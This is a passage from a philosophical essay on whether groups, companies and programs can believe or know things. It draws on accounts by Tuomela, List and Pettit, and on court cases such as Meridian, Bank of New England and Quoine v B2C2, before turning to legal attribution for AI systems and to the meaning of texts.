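Tuomela's own account centres on this right to decide. He called the people whose positions let them settle a group's views its "operative" members. A group believes something, roughly, when its operative members jointly accept it in their official roles. They needn't believe it themselves, and Tuomela said that the group's resulting attitudes are, strictly speaking, acceptances rather than beliefs. In IBM's case, the operative members might be the directors and the finance department. California's knowledge of carcinogens is similar.

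Tuomela argued that a group has no brain or feelings, so it lacks the "intrinsic" mental states that people have. It can have only "extrinsic" ones, which people, mainly its members, construct and attribute to it. He compared these states to those of a character in a play. An actor may cross the stage to greet a king because his character admires the king, whatever the actor himself thinks of kings. Similarly, directors who privately expect a merger to fail may hire staff for the merged company because their company expects the merger to succeed.

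On this account, a company's beliefs depend on people constitutively, but they are as real as a five-dollar bill. Members can be wrong about what their group believes. For instance, a director who missed a meeting may think last year's policy still holds. Outsiders can be wrong too. If an employee deliberately acts against the company's basic aims, customers may think the company has acted, although in Tuomela's view it hasn't.

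It is still unclear whether attributing a belief to something can ever make it a believer. People gave the calculator's display its meaning without making the calculator think anything. A company is different because its members then act on the attributed belief, combine it with the company's other beliefs and give it up when the evidence changes. If this is what makes the company a believer, the attribution matters because of how it affects the company's behaviour, not because somebody made it.

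The philosopher Shokri tries to explain group belief by what the members believe. On his account, a group believes something if enough of its members believe that it is true given certain considerations of the group's, and also believe that most of the others think this. A director who expects the merger to fail could still believe that, given the figures before the board, it will succeed. The account therefore allows for private disagreement while grounding the group's belief in its members' beliefs. But the members' beliefs differ in content from the group's, since the company believes that the merger will succeed and the directors believe only that this follows from the figures.

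### A committee that has to be consistent

Gilbert and Tuomela allowed a group to hold a view that its members don't believe. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that some groups can hardly avoid doing so. Suppose a committee of three runs a village hall. It has to decide whether the roof is unsafe, whether the insurer will pay for repairs, and whether both of these things are true. The members vote like this:

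| | The roof is unsafe (p) | The insurer will pay (q) | Both are true (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent. Member 2, for example, thinks the insurer won't pay, so she has to deny that both claims are true. But the majority view is inconsistent, because most members accept the first claim, most accept the second, and most deny that both are true.

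This wouldn't matter in an opinion poll, and List says we shouldn't be surprised if a summary of different people's views is inconsistent. But a committee that acts on its views can't sensibly hire a builder because the roof is unsafe and the insurer will pay, and then draw up a budget that assumes one of these claims is false. To answer all three questions consistently, it has to overrule a majority on at least one of them, either by accepting that both claims are true, which two members deny, or by rejecting a separate claim that two members accept.

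Many committees vote on each claim separately and then work out what follows. This committee would then conclude that the roof is unsafe and the insurer will pay, although only one member believes both. If there is a third claim, the committee can even reach a conclusion that none of its members believes. Suppose the members must also decide whether a builder is free in June, and each denies a different one of the three claims. Two members accept each claim, so the committee concludes that all three are true, while every member thinks that one is false. This is a better example than the politicians, because the committee reached its conclusion by reasoning about what is true, not by giving in to pressure.

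### How the group still depends on its members

If a group reasons in this way, we can't always tell what it thinks about a claim from what its members think about that claim. Suppose member 3, who already denies that the roof is unsafe, now also denies that the insurer will pay. One member still thinks that both claims are true, and two still disagree. But a majority now thinks that the insurer won't pay, so the committee no longer accepts that both claims are true. Quinton's account doesn't allow for a committee to change its view of the combined claim, as this one has, when none of its members has done so.

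The committee's beliefs still depend on its members. If we know how each member voted on each question and what procedure the committee follows, we know what it concluded. List and Pettit agreed, claiming that a group's view on one question generally depends on its members' views on many questions. They thought this left nothing mysterious about group agency.

Not every group has to overrule its majority. A committee can let one consistent member decide everything, or it can leave some questions open. But a committee that needs to know by Friday whether to close the hall may not be able to leave them open, and one that lets a single member decide no longer gives its members an equal say.

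Flanagan (2017) instead concludes from such votes that group agency, unlike individual agency, is non-rational. He argues that a group's intention must follow from its members' attitudes by a rule, such as majority voting. He may be right about groups that decide everything by majority vote. But voting on the separate claims and working out the rest from the results is also a rule, and it gave the hall committee a consistent set of views.

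List compares a group's beliefs with a person's, which belong to the whole person and not to some set of her nerve cells. The comparison helps explain how a committee could believe something that none of its members believes. But committee members, unlike nerve cells, have opinions about roofs, and this affects where the content of the committee's belief comes from. Suppose the village also has a chapel, and the members had all used "the roof" to mean the chapel roof. Their ballot papers could have looked the same, but the committee's conclusion would have been about the chapel. So by the changed-intentions test, the content of the committee's belief consists partly in what its members meant, even if none of them shares the belief.

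The vanishing test gives a similar result. If the members vanished, the minutes of their meeting would keep their meaning, as a letter does, but nobody would call the builder. A committee that can't act isn't an agent in List's sense, so it would no longer have beliefs of its own.

### What a group needs in order to be an agent

List defines an agent as a system that has beliefs about its surroundings, has goals, and can act to pursue those goals in line with its beliefs. An agent doesn't have to be conscious, and List accepts that thermostats may count as trivial cases. A group agent is a set of people organised so that the group meets this definition through what its members do. He thinks companies, universities, states and the US Supreme Court plausibly qualify, but the people who happen to be in Times Square at a given moment don't.

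List's definition can be short because he understands beliefs and desires by the role they play. For him, a belief is a state that represents how things are and guides action accordingly, and he leaves open what it is made of. Interpretationists will probably reach a similar verdict, as Tollefsen does for many organisations, because supposing that a company wants a bigger market share may explain its behaviour well.

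Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency. The group must pursue its purposes flexibly; its members must go along with this, authorise a voice to speak for the group, and construct what that voice says; and the group must be able to make commitments. Voting alone won't construct such a voice, since the hall committee's votes contradict one another until the members resolve the contradictions.

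Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, thinks that Pettit and List should go further. They hold that group agents are real and that human beings are persons by nature, a combination she calls unstable. In her view, a rational agent's unity always comes from effort and will, in a single human being as well as in a group. People do often notice that they have been planning on two incompatible assumptions and have to decide which to drop. But the hall committee can't do this unless its members already have views and can compare them, and it isn't clear that a person's unity depends in the same way on smaller agents inside her.

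The philosopher Arto Laitinen raised a problem for accounts on which groups adopt their beliefs one at a time. Suppose a company founded this morning has held one vote and concluded that people will buy more umbrellas this autumn. If Davidson was right that nobody can have just one belief, the company doesn't yet believe this, because it has no other views about rain, autumn or umbrellas. List and Pettit could reply that a single state can be a belief if it guides action in the right way. But a state that isn't connected to anything else has little to make it about umbrellas in particular.

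The company could also take over beliefs from its members without a vote. Every umbrella company acts as if umbrellas keep people dry, presumably because all its staff believe it, though no board has ever voted on the question. If so, an account like Quinton's may be right about most of what an institution believes, and accounts like Tuomela's or List's may be needed mainly for matters it has formally decided.

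### Whether only the members act

Some philosophers accept nearly everything in the voting example but deny that the committee believes anything. In *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, Kirk Ludwig (2017) argues that when an institution acts, the only agents are individual people. When villagers push a car out of a ditch, he thinks, each of them contributes to one event, the car's moving, and we don't need to suppose that a further agent, the village, pushed it too.

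Institutions are more complicated because most of their members do nothing when the institution acts. If a spokeswoman announces that a company is recalling its kettles, the company has made an announcement, although only she has spoken. Ludwig explains this by her role. Other people have accepted that what she says in certain circumstances counts as the company's announcement, just as people accept that certain pieces of paper count as money. Proxy agency, as he calls this, doesn't require the company to have a mind, because the explanation relies only on the attitudes of the spokeswoman and the people who gave her the role.

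Ludwig could treat the hall committee in the same way. Its members have agreed to act on whatever follows from their majority votes, and they carry out this agreement when they call the builder. Each knows what the committee decided and intends to do his or her part. Saying that the committee believes the insurer will pay is then a short way of describing an arrangement among three people, one of whom doesn't expect the insurer to pay.

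Pettit replied to several views of this kind in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014). He denied that talk of group agents is only metaphor, that the agency we ascribe to a group really belongs to one or more individuals, and that we could leave group agents out of our theories of society without losing anything. The voting example bears most directly on the second claim. If a group repeated whatever its chairman thought, we could say that its beliefs were his. But when the committee concludes that the roof is unsafe, the insurer will pay and a builder is free, no one on the committee believes all three.

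This is a good reply to the view that the committee's belief is just some member's belief. It is less effective against Ludwig, who can say that no one believes the conclusion and that the members have merely agreed to act on it. Pettit would answer that a state is a belief if it represents how things are, guides action and changes with new evidence, even if it rests on an agreement. Ludwig and Pettit disagree about what a belief is, much as Searle and the interpretationists do. If playing the right role is enough to make a state a belief, a well-run committee can have beliefs even though its members carry out everything it does.

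Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, also thinks that there are only individuals. She draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who holds that early humans survived by learning to hunt with a common goal, each knowing his own part and his partner's. Chimpanzees also hunt in groups, but he thinks each one is trying to catch the monkey for itself. For Spiegel, a collective intention is the result of a rule combining individuals' intentions, and a statement such as "Russia is the aggressor" describes the synchronised actions of many people. She objects that List and Pettit add an unnecessary entity. But List and Pettit also think that the members' votes and the procedure determine the group's view. A committee can have a property that none of its members has without being an extra thing alongside them, just as three people can form a triangle though none of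 them is triangular.

The political philosopher Moen attacks the claim that treating groups as agents helps us to predict and explain what they do. He argues that List and Pettit have overlooked how members behave strategically toward one another. In the hall committee, member 2 thinks the roof is unsafe but that the insurer won't pay. If she votes honestly, the committee will conclude that the insurer will pay, and will spend money she doesn't expect it to recover. She can prevent this by voting that the roof is safe. The committee will then adopt this view by two votes to one, although two of its three members privately think the roof is unsafe.

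To predict this result, we would need to know what member 2 wants as well as what she believes, and we couldn't learn that from the committee's earlier views. So the committee's belief depends on how its members vote, and only indirectly on what they think is true. This supports Moen's claim about how groups form their views, but it is weaker evidence that ascribing beliefs to groups is useless once those views are formed. Someone who has read the minutes but never met the members can predict that the committee will keep the hall open, make no claim on its insurance and turn the builder away. How long such predictions stay accurate will vary between institutions, and they won't be much use for a committee whose members reopen every decision.

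### How people understand statements about groups

In *Intuitions about consciousness* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate how natural various sentences about an imaginary company, Acme Corp., sounded on a scale from 1 to 7. Sentences that ascribed beliefs, intentions, desires or decisions to Acme averaged above 5, while those that ascribed experiences to it, such as feeling great joy, averaged below 4. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people are willing to ascribe attitudes to groups but are reluctant to ascribe feelings to them.

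In another comparison, "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" scored about 5, while "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" scored about 2. But the first sentence also mentions what Acme is upset about, and that alone could make it sound more natural.

The ratings also don't show whom people think the sentences are about. Mark Phelan, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols argued in *Thinking things and feeling things* (2013) that people often understand a statement about what a company thinks as a statement about its members. If so, someone can find "Acme believes that its profits will rise" natural without thinking that Acme itself believes anything. But Acme's members have feelings too, so on this view we might expect "Acme is feeling joy" to sound just as natural. Perhaps it sounds odd because people know of no reason for everyone at a company to feel joy at once, whereas its managers may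 well all have seen the same forecast.

Adrianna Jenkins and colleagues (2014) tested this more directly in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions to Group Agents*. In their first experiment, people were sometimes willing to ascribe a mental state to a group but not to any of its members. This is hard to explain if statements about groups are always statements about their members. The result doesn't show how often people understand such statements in each way. The same person may well do both, taking a statement about a crowd to be about its members and a statement about a court to be about the court itself.

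In their second experiment, Jenkins and colleagues scanned people's brains while they read about the mental states of individuals and groups, and while they predicted what each would do. Some brain regions, including the temporo-parietal junction, are typically active when we think about other people's minds. The researchers found no difference in these regions' activity between groups and individuals. This suggests that we use much the same abilities to think about groups as we do to think about people. But someone who understood "Acme wants to expand" as a remark about Acme's managers would also be thinking about minds, so we can't tell from the scans whether people took the sentences to be about the groups themselves or about their members.

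Suppose further experiments showed that nearly everyone takes "Acme believes that its profits will rise" to be about Acme itself. We would then know what would make the sentence true as people use it, but not whether it is true. To find out, we would have to check whether Acme has any state that guides what it does and changes with the evidence. If everyone instead took the sentence to be about the managers, it could be true of a company with no beliefs of its own. But even then, the hall committee would have reached a conclusion that none of its members accepts.

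The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a stronger argument from what people do. Courts and customers hold tobacco companies responsible for their actions, and they don't mean this metaphorically. If a company can be responsible only for acts it intended, its intentions can't be metaphorical either. This shows that when we blame companies, we assume they have intentions, or something that can stand in for them. But Ludwig could say that the intentions of people in their official roles are enough, and people would blame companies in much the same way if he were right.

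## How law attributes knowledge to companies and to software

Judges must settle whether a company has a mind, because many laws penalise a company only if it knew or intended something. Courts have therefore had to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's and, more recently, whose knowledge counts when a computer program makes a deal that no person has looked at.

Under the long-standing American doctrine of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), an employer knows whatever an employee learns in the course of her work. If a warehouse manager discovers that a batch of kettles leaks, the company knows it too, even if she tells nobody.

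Tollefsen reports several complaints about this doctrine. A company may have to answer for a rogue employee. It may also escape punishment because no single employee knew enough, which can easily happen by accident in a large business. The doctrine also gives companies a reason to keep their employees ignorant, since a prosecutor can use whatever any of them knows.

### Whose knowledge counts

In 1990 a group tried to take over a cash-rich New Zealand company, hoping to pay for it with the company's own money. They needed a loan until they could get at that money. Koo, the chief investment officer of a Hong Kong investment firm called Meridian, and another Meridian employee provided one by misusing funds that the firm managed. As a result, Meridian briefly held a large stake in the New Zealand company. The law required any such holder to give notice as soon as it knew of its holding, but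 Meridian gave none, and its board and managing director did not know the stake existed.

The New Zealand Court of Appeal held that Meridian knew because Koo was its "directing mind and will". According to a lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018), a London society of barristers, that phrase came from a case eighty years earlier about cargo lost when a ship ran aground. Judges had come to treat it as a general test of whose mind was the company's.

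Lord Hoffmann replaced this test in the Privy Council case *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995). He said that what a company does or knows depends on rules of attribution, which specify whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. Some are in the company's constitution, such as a rule that a board vote is a decision of the company. Others are the ordinary rules about employees and agents. If these rules would defeat the purpose of a particular law, the court has to work out a special rule for that law.

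The law in this case was meant to make large shareholders reveal themselves promptly. If only the board's knowledge counted, a board could put off giving notice by not asking what its investment managers had bought. The Privy Council therefore held that Meridian knew of its stake when the person who acquired it with the company's authority knew, whether or not Koo was the company's directing mind generally.

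Different laws can require different rules for attributing acts and knowledge to a company. Lord Hoffmann pointed out that a company that authorises an employee to drive a lorry isn't necessarily guilty of manslaughter if he kills someone by driving recklessly. So a company could know something for the purposes of one law but not another, even at the same time and with the same staff. He added that "there is in fact no such thing as the company as such", only the rules that apply to it.

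Meridian's knowledge therefore depended constitutively on people, since it consisted of Koo's knowledge and a rule that counted his knowledge as the company's. This isn't quite a group belief in Tuomela's sense, because Koo was hiding the scheme from the board and it is doubtful that he had accepted anything on Meridian's behalf.

Most judges and commentators have adopted Lord Hoffmann's approach, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2021), but critics complain that it makes the outcome of cases hard to predict. That is a serious fault in a legal rule, and it would be a stranger one in a theory of what companies believe, because a belief shouldn't depend on how a court later interprets a statute.

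### Adding up what employees know

Koo knew everything that Meridian had to know, but in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the First Circuit, a US federal appeals court, approved a way for a company to know something that none of its employees knows. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from one branch of the bank. Each time, he gave a single teller two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and received all the money at once. Federal rules required the bank to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within fifteen days, but it reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

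The bank was guilty only if it had willfully failed to report the withdrawals, so the prosecution had to prove that it knew of its duty. The trial judge gave the jury two ways to find this knowledge. If any employee, acting within her job, knew that the bank had to report withdrawals made with several checks, then the bank knew it. The jury could also add up what different employees knew. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another part and C a third, the bank knew all of it.

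The bank objected that a company doesn't know something merely because one part has half the information and another part has the other half. The appeals court answered that companies divide knowledge into small components and that the company's knowledge is the total of those components. It called the judge's instruction "not only proper but necessary".

In Tollefsen's version of the case, three tellers each cashed a separate check, and their supervisor knew the reporting rule but not the transactions, so nobody knew there was anything to report. According to the judgment, however, one teller handled all the checks on each visit. The head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy, knew both how McDonough withdrew his money and that there was a duty to file reports. Another teller testified that Murphy once chose not to file one because McDonough was "a good customer". The jury acquitted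 both head tellers of helping the bank break the law, but this doesn't show that they knew nothing.

The court approved the idea of collective knowledge, but the jury could have convicted the bank without combining what different employees knew. The case is therefore not a clear example of a bank knowing something that no employee knew.

Suppose a hotel receptionist knows that the guest in room 12 is allergic to nuts, and the cook knows that tonight's sauce contains them. If we add up what the two employees know, the hotel knows that the sauce is dangerous for the guest. But nobody warns him, because nobody has put the two facts together. The hotel "knows" this only in the way the FBI did when, according to the 9/11 Commission, it was unable to know what it knew. On List's account, the hotel doesn't believe that the sauce is dangerous, because a belief has to guide action.

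A court may still have good reasons to hold the hotel responsible, because the hotel should have had a way to pass on information about allergies. But then it would be more accurate to say that the hotel should have known. The bank similarly complained that the instruction encouraged the jury to convict it for having a poor communications network. The trial judge's other instructions partly met this complaint, because the jury couldn't convict the bank just by adding up knowledge. It also had to find either that an employee had willfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties.

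### Whether a ruling can create the knowledge it ascribes

Tollefsen thinks it is a mistake to look for a state that the court detected. She says most philosophers who write about group belief assume that we ascribe attitudes to find the existing causes of behaviour. She follows the philosopher Victoria McGeer, who argues that ascribing attitudes also regulates people and so makes them easier to understand. If Tollefsen tells a friend that she intends to go to the gym with him, he will expect to see her there and can ask her why if she stays at home. Her statement is closer to a commitment than to a report about her inner life, and it helps to make her someone who goes to the gym.

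Tollefsen thinks companies regulate themselves in the same way. In 1999 the tobacco company Philip Morris began to present itself, to its employees and the public, as a responsible company that was "working to make a difference". Whatever the company's motives, this story created expectations about what it would do next. Courts can also regulate companies from outside by holding them to a norm. Her example is the software that banks brought in after the Bank of New England ruling. She suggests that we can see such reliable procedures as a form of knowledge. A later court can point to these procedures when it says that a bank knew about a transaction.

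But if the court wasn't detecting anything, its original ascription seems to have been false. Software that a bank installs after a ruling can't make it true that the bank knew something years earlier. The gym example doesn't help, because Tollefsen's statement to her friend is about what she is going to do, while the court's was about something the bank had already done and was punished for.

Tollefsen could reply that the ascription was true from the start in a legal sense, just as California knew about glyphosate in the statutory sense. The ruling would then be like an umpire's decision, which settles how the game continues even if the umpire misjudged where the ball landed. This reply avoids the falsehood, but it means that what was true in 1987 was only that the bank had a legal status, which is different from what became true later, when banks acquired a way of combining information.

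It is also hard to tell whether the banks changed because knowledge was ascribed to them, since legislators can often change how a company behaves just by telling it what to do. By the time of the appeal, the Treasury had amended its regulations to require banks to treat a customer's cash transactions on the same day as a single transaction if they totaled more than $10,000. A bank with many branches would need to combine its records to obey this rule, whether or not any court had said that it had collective knowledge.

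Some ascriptions do seem to detect a state that already exists. One of Tollefsen's own examples concerns a researcher, Stanton Glantz, who received several thousand pages of Brown and Williamson documents in 1994. He and his colleagues concluded that the tobacco company had been well aware for more than thirty years that cigarettes were addictive, and had hidden scientific evidence from the public. If they were right, the company had been acting on this knowledge long before they ascribed it. Tollefsen accepts that ascriptions can detect states as well as construct them, so the example limits her argument without refuting it.

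She also accepts that a ruling may change only individual people. Suppose one bank responds to a ruling by teaching every teller to add up a customer's checks. What each teller has learned can explain the bank's better behaviour. Another bank installs a program that combines withdrawals from all its branches and automatically files a report. This bank now has a state that no employee shares, and that state changes with new information and guides what the bank does.

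Tollefsen's explanation of why people ascribe attitudes to institutions works for both banks, because the ruling has made both more predictable. Her further suggestion, that the institution comes to have something like knowledge, fits only the second bank, where the new state is in software. The next question is therefore what courts say about a program that acts when nobody is watching.

### A program that sold at 250 times the market price

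The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned thirteen trades that two companies' programs had made without human involvement. Quoine ran an exchange for swapping one cryptocurrency for another, and placed about 98 per cent of the exchange's market-making orders, the standing offers to buy and sell that allow others to trade. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make a necessary change to the program that placed these orders. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped making new offers, and over the next six days the list of available orders grew very short.

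B2C2 traded on the exchange with a program that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed. The program normally calculated its prices from the twenty best orders on the list. Boonen had foreseen that the list might sometimes be empty, and that the program would then stop because it had no orders to calculate from. He therefore gave it a fallback "deep price" of ten bitcoins for one unit of another currency, ether. The market price at the time of the trades was about 0.04 bitcoins.

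On 19 April the shortage of orders caused Quoine's system to calculate that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was the offer from B2C2's program, at or just below ten bitcoins per ether. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for ether worth about 12 bitcoins. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

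Quoine's main defence relied on the law of mistake. If a shop accidentally offers a $500 camera for $5 and a customer accepts, knowing the price is a mistake, the contract may be void. A court can also set the contract aside if the customer should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Quoine argued that the two borrowers had mistakenly believed they were buying at close to the market price, and that B2C2 knew this or should have known it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the program had made them.

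The court held that the borrowers were mistaken only about whether the exchange would work properly, not about the terms of the contracts. That was enough to defeat the stricter form of the defence, but the judges also considered what B2C2 knew. They decided that when deterministic programs make a contract, the relevant knowledge is that of the programmers. A deterministic program always produces the same output from the same input and does what its programmer set it up to do, so the judges thought they should work backwards from the output and ask why he had programmed it that way.

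The judges also had to decide when Boonen needed to have this knowledge. Critics of the trial court's decision had objected that the mistake happened long after he wrote the program and that he could not have foreseen it. The judges answered that he didn't have to foresee the particular mistake. It would be enough if, when he wrote the program, he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept the deep price, and acted to take advantage of such a mistake. They also counted knowledge gained after that, up to the moment of the contract, because a person might discover that a finished program was exploiting a mistake and deliberately leave it running.

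The trial judge had found that Boonen had no such plan. Boonen first set the deep price very high, then cut it to fifty bitcoins and later to ten. He mainly wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he thought a trade at that price was unlikely. The appeal judges accepted these findings, so B2C2 won on this point.

The ruling makes the result of the changed-intentions test clear. If Boonen had written exactly the same program to profit from other people's errors, it would have offered the same price at the same moment, but B2C2 would have had the relevant knowledge. Under the law of mistake, what B2C2 "knew" when its program acted consisted in facts about Boonen's mind. For the same reason, the program couldn't pass the lone-attitude test, since B2C2 had no actual knowledge of something unless Boonen or someone running the program knew it.

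Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, reports in *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) that four judges formed the majority. The fifth, Jonathan Mance, dissented. As the Singapore Law Review's *Algorithmic Contracts* explains, he thought a court could set a contract aside if a reasonable person aware of the circumstances would have found it obvious that something had gone fundamentally wrong. On this approach, the timing of the mistake doesn't matter, and the court doesn't need to find out what Boonen was thinking when he chose the number ten.

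The majority had rejected a similar proposal from Quoine, which asked the court to imagine the traders meeting on the floor of an exchange just before the deal. They found this artificial because the traders had agreed to let programs make their contracts and hadn't bargained for a chance to review the results. That is a reasonable point about the agreement, but it is also rather artificial to look for knowledge of a trade in the mind of someone who wrote a program beforehand and didn't think about how the trade might happen. Mance's approach avoids this because it uses the reasonable person only as a standard for judging the trade, so nobody has to have had the relevant thought.

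### When no programmer foresaw the behaviour

Now suppose B2C2 had used a neural network that it had trained to make money by trading, and that during training the network had learned to raise its prices enormously whenever other orders disappeared. Suppose also that none of the engineers had chosen or noticed this strategy. Training may still have given some part of the network the function of carrying it out.

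It isn't certain that the Singapore rule applies to such a system. The court defined a "deterministic" program as one that always gives the same output for the same input and can't develop its own responses to new conditions. A trained network can meet the first part of this definition even though it developed its own responses during training. If its weights are fixed and it makes no random choices, it will always respond the same way to the same list of orders, but no programmer chose that response. The court's reason for looking at the programmer's mind depends on the second part of the definition, because an engineer who never chose the high price had no reason for choosing it.

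If a court applied the rule anyway, it would probably find that the company knew nothing, and the trades would stand. The company would then benefit from its poor understanding of its own system, much as companies can benefit under *respondeat superior* from keeping their employees ignorant.

The ruling offers some protection against this. An engineer who sees the strange trades in the records and leaves the network running has acquired the knowledge in time. The court also treated deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge. Because it required knowledge only of a type of mistake, an engineer might know enough if she expected her network to exploit other traders' errors, even if she couldn't say which ones. These rules don't help if the engineers tested the network carefully and its behaviour still surprised them.

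Boonen designed almost all of B2C2's software, but at a large company hundreds of people may help to build a trained system. One engineer may know that the network raises its prices when orders are scarce, while another knows that orders become scarce mainly when the exchange has broken down. A court that added up their knowledge, as in the bank case, could conclude that the company knew its customers would be making a mistake, even though no engineer had that thought and the network may not have had it either.

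### Reading an intention off a system

The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant has proposed a way to find a company's state of mind without looking for a guilty individual. On her account, which she calls systems intentionality, a company shows what it intends through the systems, policies and practices it adopts and operates, whether clerks or computers carry them out. If a shop's checkout program adds an unwanted warranty to every order, and the shop keeps using the program, we can infer that the shop intends to sell people warranties they didn't ask for.

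In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), the High Court of Australia upheld a finding that a college had acted unconscionably when it dropped two safeguards for new students in order to increase its income. The students took on government loans for their courses. The college had previously telephoned them to check that they wanted to enrol, and had withdrawn inactive students before they became liable for the fees. Some of the judges drew on Bant's work in discussing how a company's system of conduct can reveal its state of mind. But the case did not involve AI, and it gives only limited support to a general theory of corporate intention, because the consumer law that applied expressly covers systems of conduct and the college's managers had made a deliberate change.

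Bant's account does better than the Singapore rule when a trained system surprises its makers and they keep using it. A company that knows its network charges absurd prices whenever an exchange breaks down, and relies on the profits, has made this part of how it does business. Calling the behaviour the company's intention is less natural before anyone has noticed it. Systems often have regular effects that nobody adopted them for, as when a restaurant that takes no bookings has an unwanted queue every Saturday.

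Someone who infers intentions from systems also has to describe what a system is for, and more than one description may fit. B2C2's program looked the same whether the deep price was meant to keep the program running or to catch careless buyers. The trial judge could choose between these explanations because Boonen testified about how he arrived at the number. Bant could look instead at B2C2's wider practices, such as whether it watched for trades at the deep price and what it did when they happened. That would often show which explanation was right, but if it didn't, we would have to ask what people at B2C2 used the program for, as with Haugeland's dominoes and pegs.

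### Proposals and laws on AI

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, published a discussion paper called *AI and the Law* in July 2025. The paper describes the worry that when an AI system acts with little human control, no person may have the knowledge or intention that a law requires. It makes no proposals, but it raises the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, so that they could be liable themselves. It describes this as a radical step.

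Making an AI system a legal person wouldn't settle how courts should attribute knowledge to it. Meridian was already a legal person, and the courts still had to decide whose knowledge counted as its own. Judges could attribute the developers' knowledge to the AI system or look for knowledge in its internal states. Only the second method would require them to consider whether the system believes anything.

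Recent American statutes have avoided that question by focusing on the people and companies involved. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue, for example, that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The law does not ascribe any knowledge to the system.

A Texas law that took effect in the same month forbids people to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A system's unequal effects are not enough by themselves to prove that intent. Suppose a company trains a program to sort job applications, and the program learns to reject older applicants although nobody at the company wanted this. Liability under the Texas law would depend on what the program's developer or user intended, even though someone might say that the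 program itself is trying to avoid hiring older people. Other laws against discrimination may still apply.

### Legal knowledge as evidence about minds

We can judge how much a ruling tells us about a mind by considering what would have changed it. If New Zealand had passed a law under which only the board's knowledge counted, Meridian would not have known about its stake, although everything in its offices would have been the same. Changing a legal definition can't change what somebody believed, so the ruling that Meridian knew is mainly about its legal position. The finding that Koo knew is different, because he would have known what he had bought whatever the legal rule was.

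Even when the law ascribes knowledge to a human being, it isn't always describing her mind. A court can find that a person had constructive knowledge of something she never thought about, if a reasonable person in her position would have known it. That finding doesn't imply that she believed it, and a finding of collective knowledge likewise doesn't imply that a bank believed what it is held to have known.

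These rules don't show that companies and programs lack minds either. When Lord Hoffmann said that there is no such thing as the company as such, he was talking about what lawyers mean when they say that a company has done something. A group could satisfy List's conditions for having beliefs even if no lawyer ever needed to mention them. In the Singapore case, the law of mistake required somebody's knowledge, and the judges looked at Boonen's mind because it was the obvious place to find it. They had no reason to ask whether the program believed that ether was worth ten bitcoins.

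The evidence that courts collect can be more useful to a philosopher than their verdicts. In May 1983 the Bank of New England sent all its branch managers and head tellers a memo saying that reportable transactions included several transactions that together came to more than $10,000 in a day. The branch's manual contained a similar instruction, and one of the bank's auditors had discussed the duty to report with the head tellers. The appeals court cited all this to show that the bank had "ample knowledge". Someone with List's view of belief would also want this sort of evidence, because it shows that the information was in a form that could guide what the bank did. They would next need to find out whether it ever did, for instance whether the branch reported other customers who used several checks.

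## Whose intention a text carries

A text can't act or respond to new evidence, so it fails List's conditions for being an agent and has no behaviour for an interpretationist to explain. Yet lawyers say that a statute intends some result, and critics say that a poem mocks a king. If such statements are true, it is presumably because of what people intended or understood, but it is often hard to say which people.

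### Meaning, saying and intending

In *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology*, a talk for language researchers, Bender (2021) discussed a sign that reads "Dogs must be carried". A passenger might take it to mean that everyone must carry a dog, and protest that nobody told him to bring one. The words allow this reading, just as "Shoes must be worn" requires barefoot people to find shoes.

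Bender said that the sign has no intentions of its own, because it is just a piece of metal, and that it represents what some person or group intends to communicate. If the sign is beside an escalator, the railway company probably wants to keep paws out of the machinery.

A text's meaning is also different from what anyone says with it. Anyone who knows English can work out what the sign's words mean while it is still in a stack at the factory. Bender calls this standing meaning. But nobody has told passengers to do anything until the railway puts the sign up. If a student steals it and hangs it in her bedroom, the words keep their standing meaning, but she isn't telling her visitors to pick up their dogs.

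When people say something, they go on record as having said it. Suppose a man wondering whether to take an umbrella asks a friend if it is raining, and she says yes. If he remarks that she evidently thinks he should take it, she can answer that she didn't say that, since she has committed herself only to the claim that it is raining.

In March 2020, Bender searched for an urgent-care nurse line while helping an older relative. Google showed her a snippet from a health provider's page, but the service was only for enrolled patients. In Bender's view, the provider was committed to the passage in its full context, while Google was committed to the passage answering her question. So Google used the provider's words to make a claim the provider had not made.

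### The poem on the beach

In *Protiv teorije*, the Croatian translation of "Against Theory", Knapp and Michaels (1982) imagine someone walking on a beach who finds squiggles in the sand. From a few steps back, she sees that they spell out the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal". She can understand the words without wondering who wrote them, so this looks like a case of meaning without intention. Then a wave washes up and recedes, leaving the second stanza below the first.

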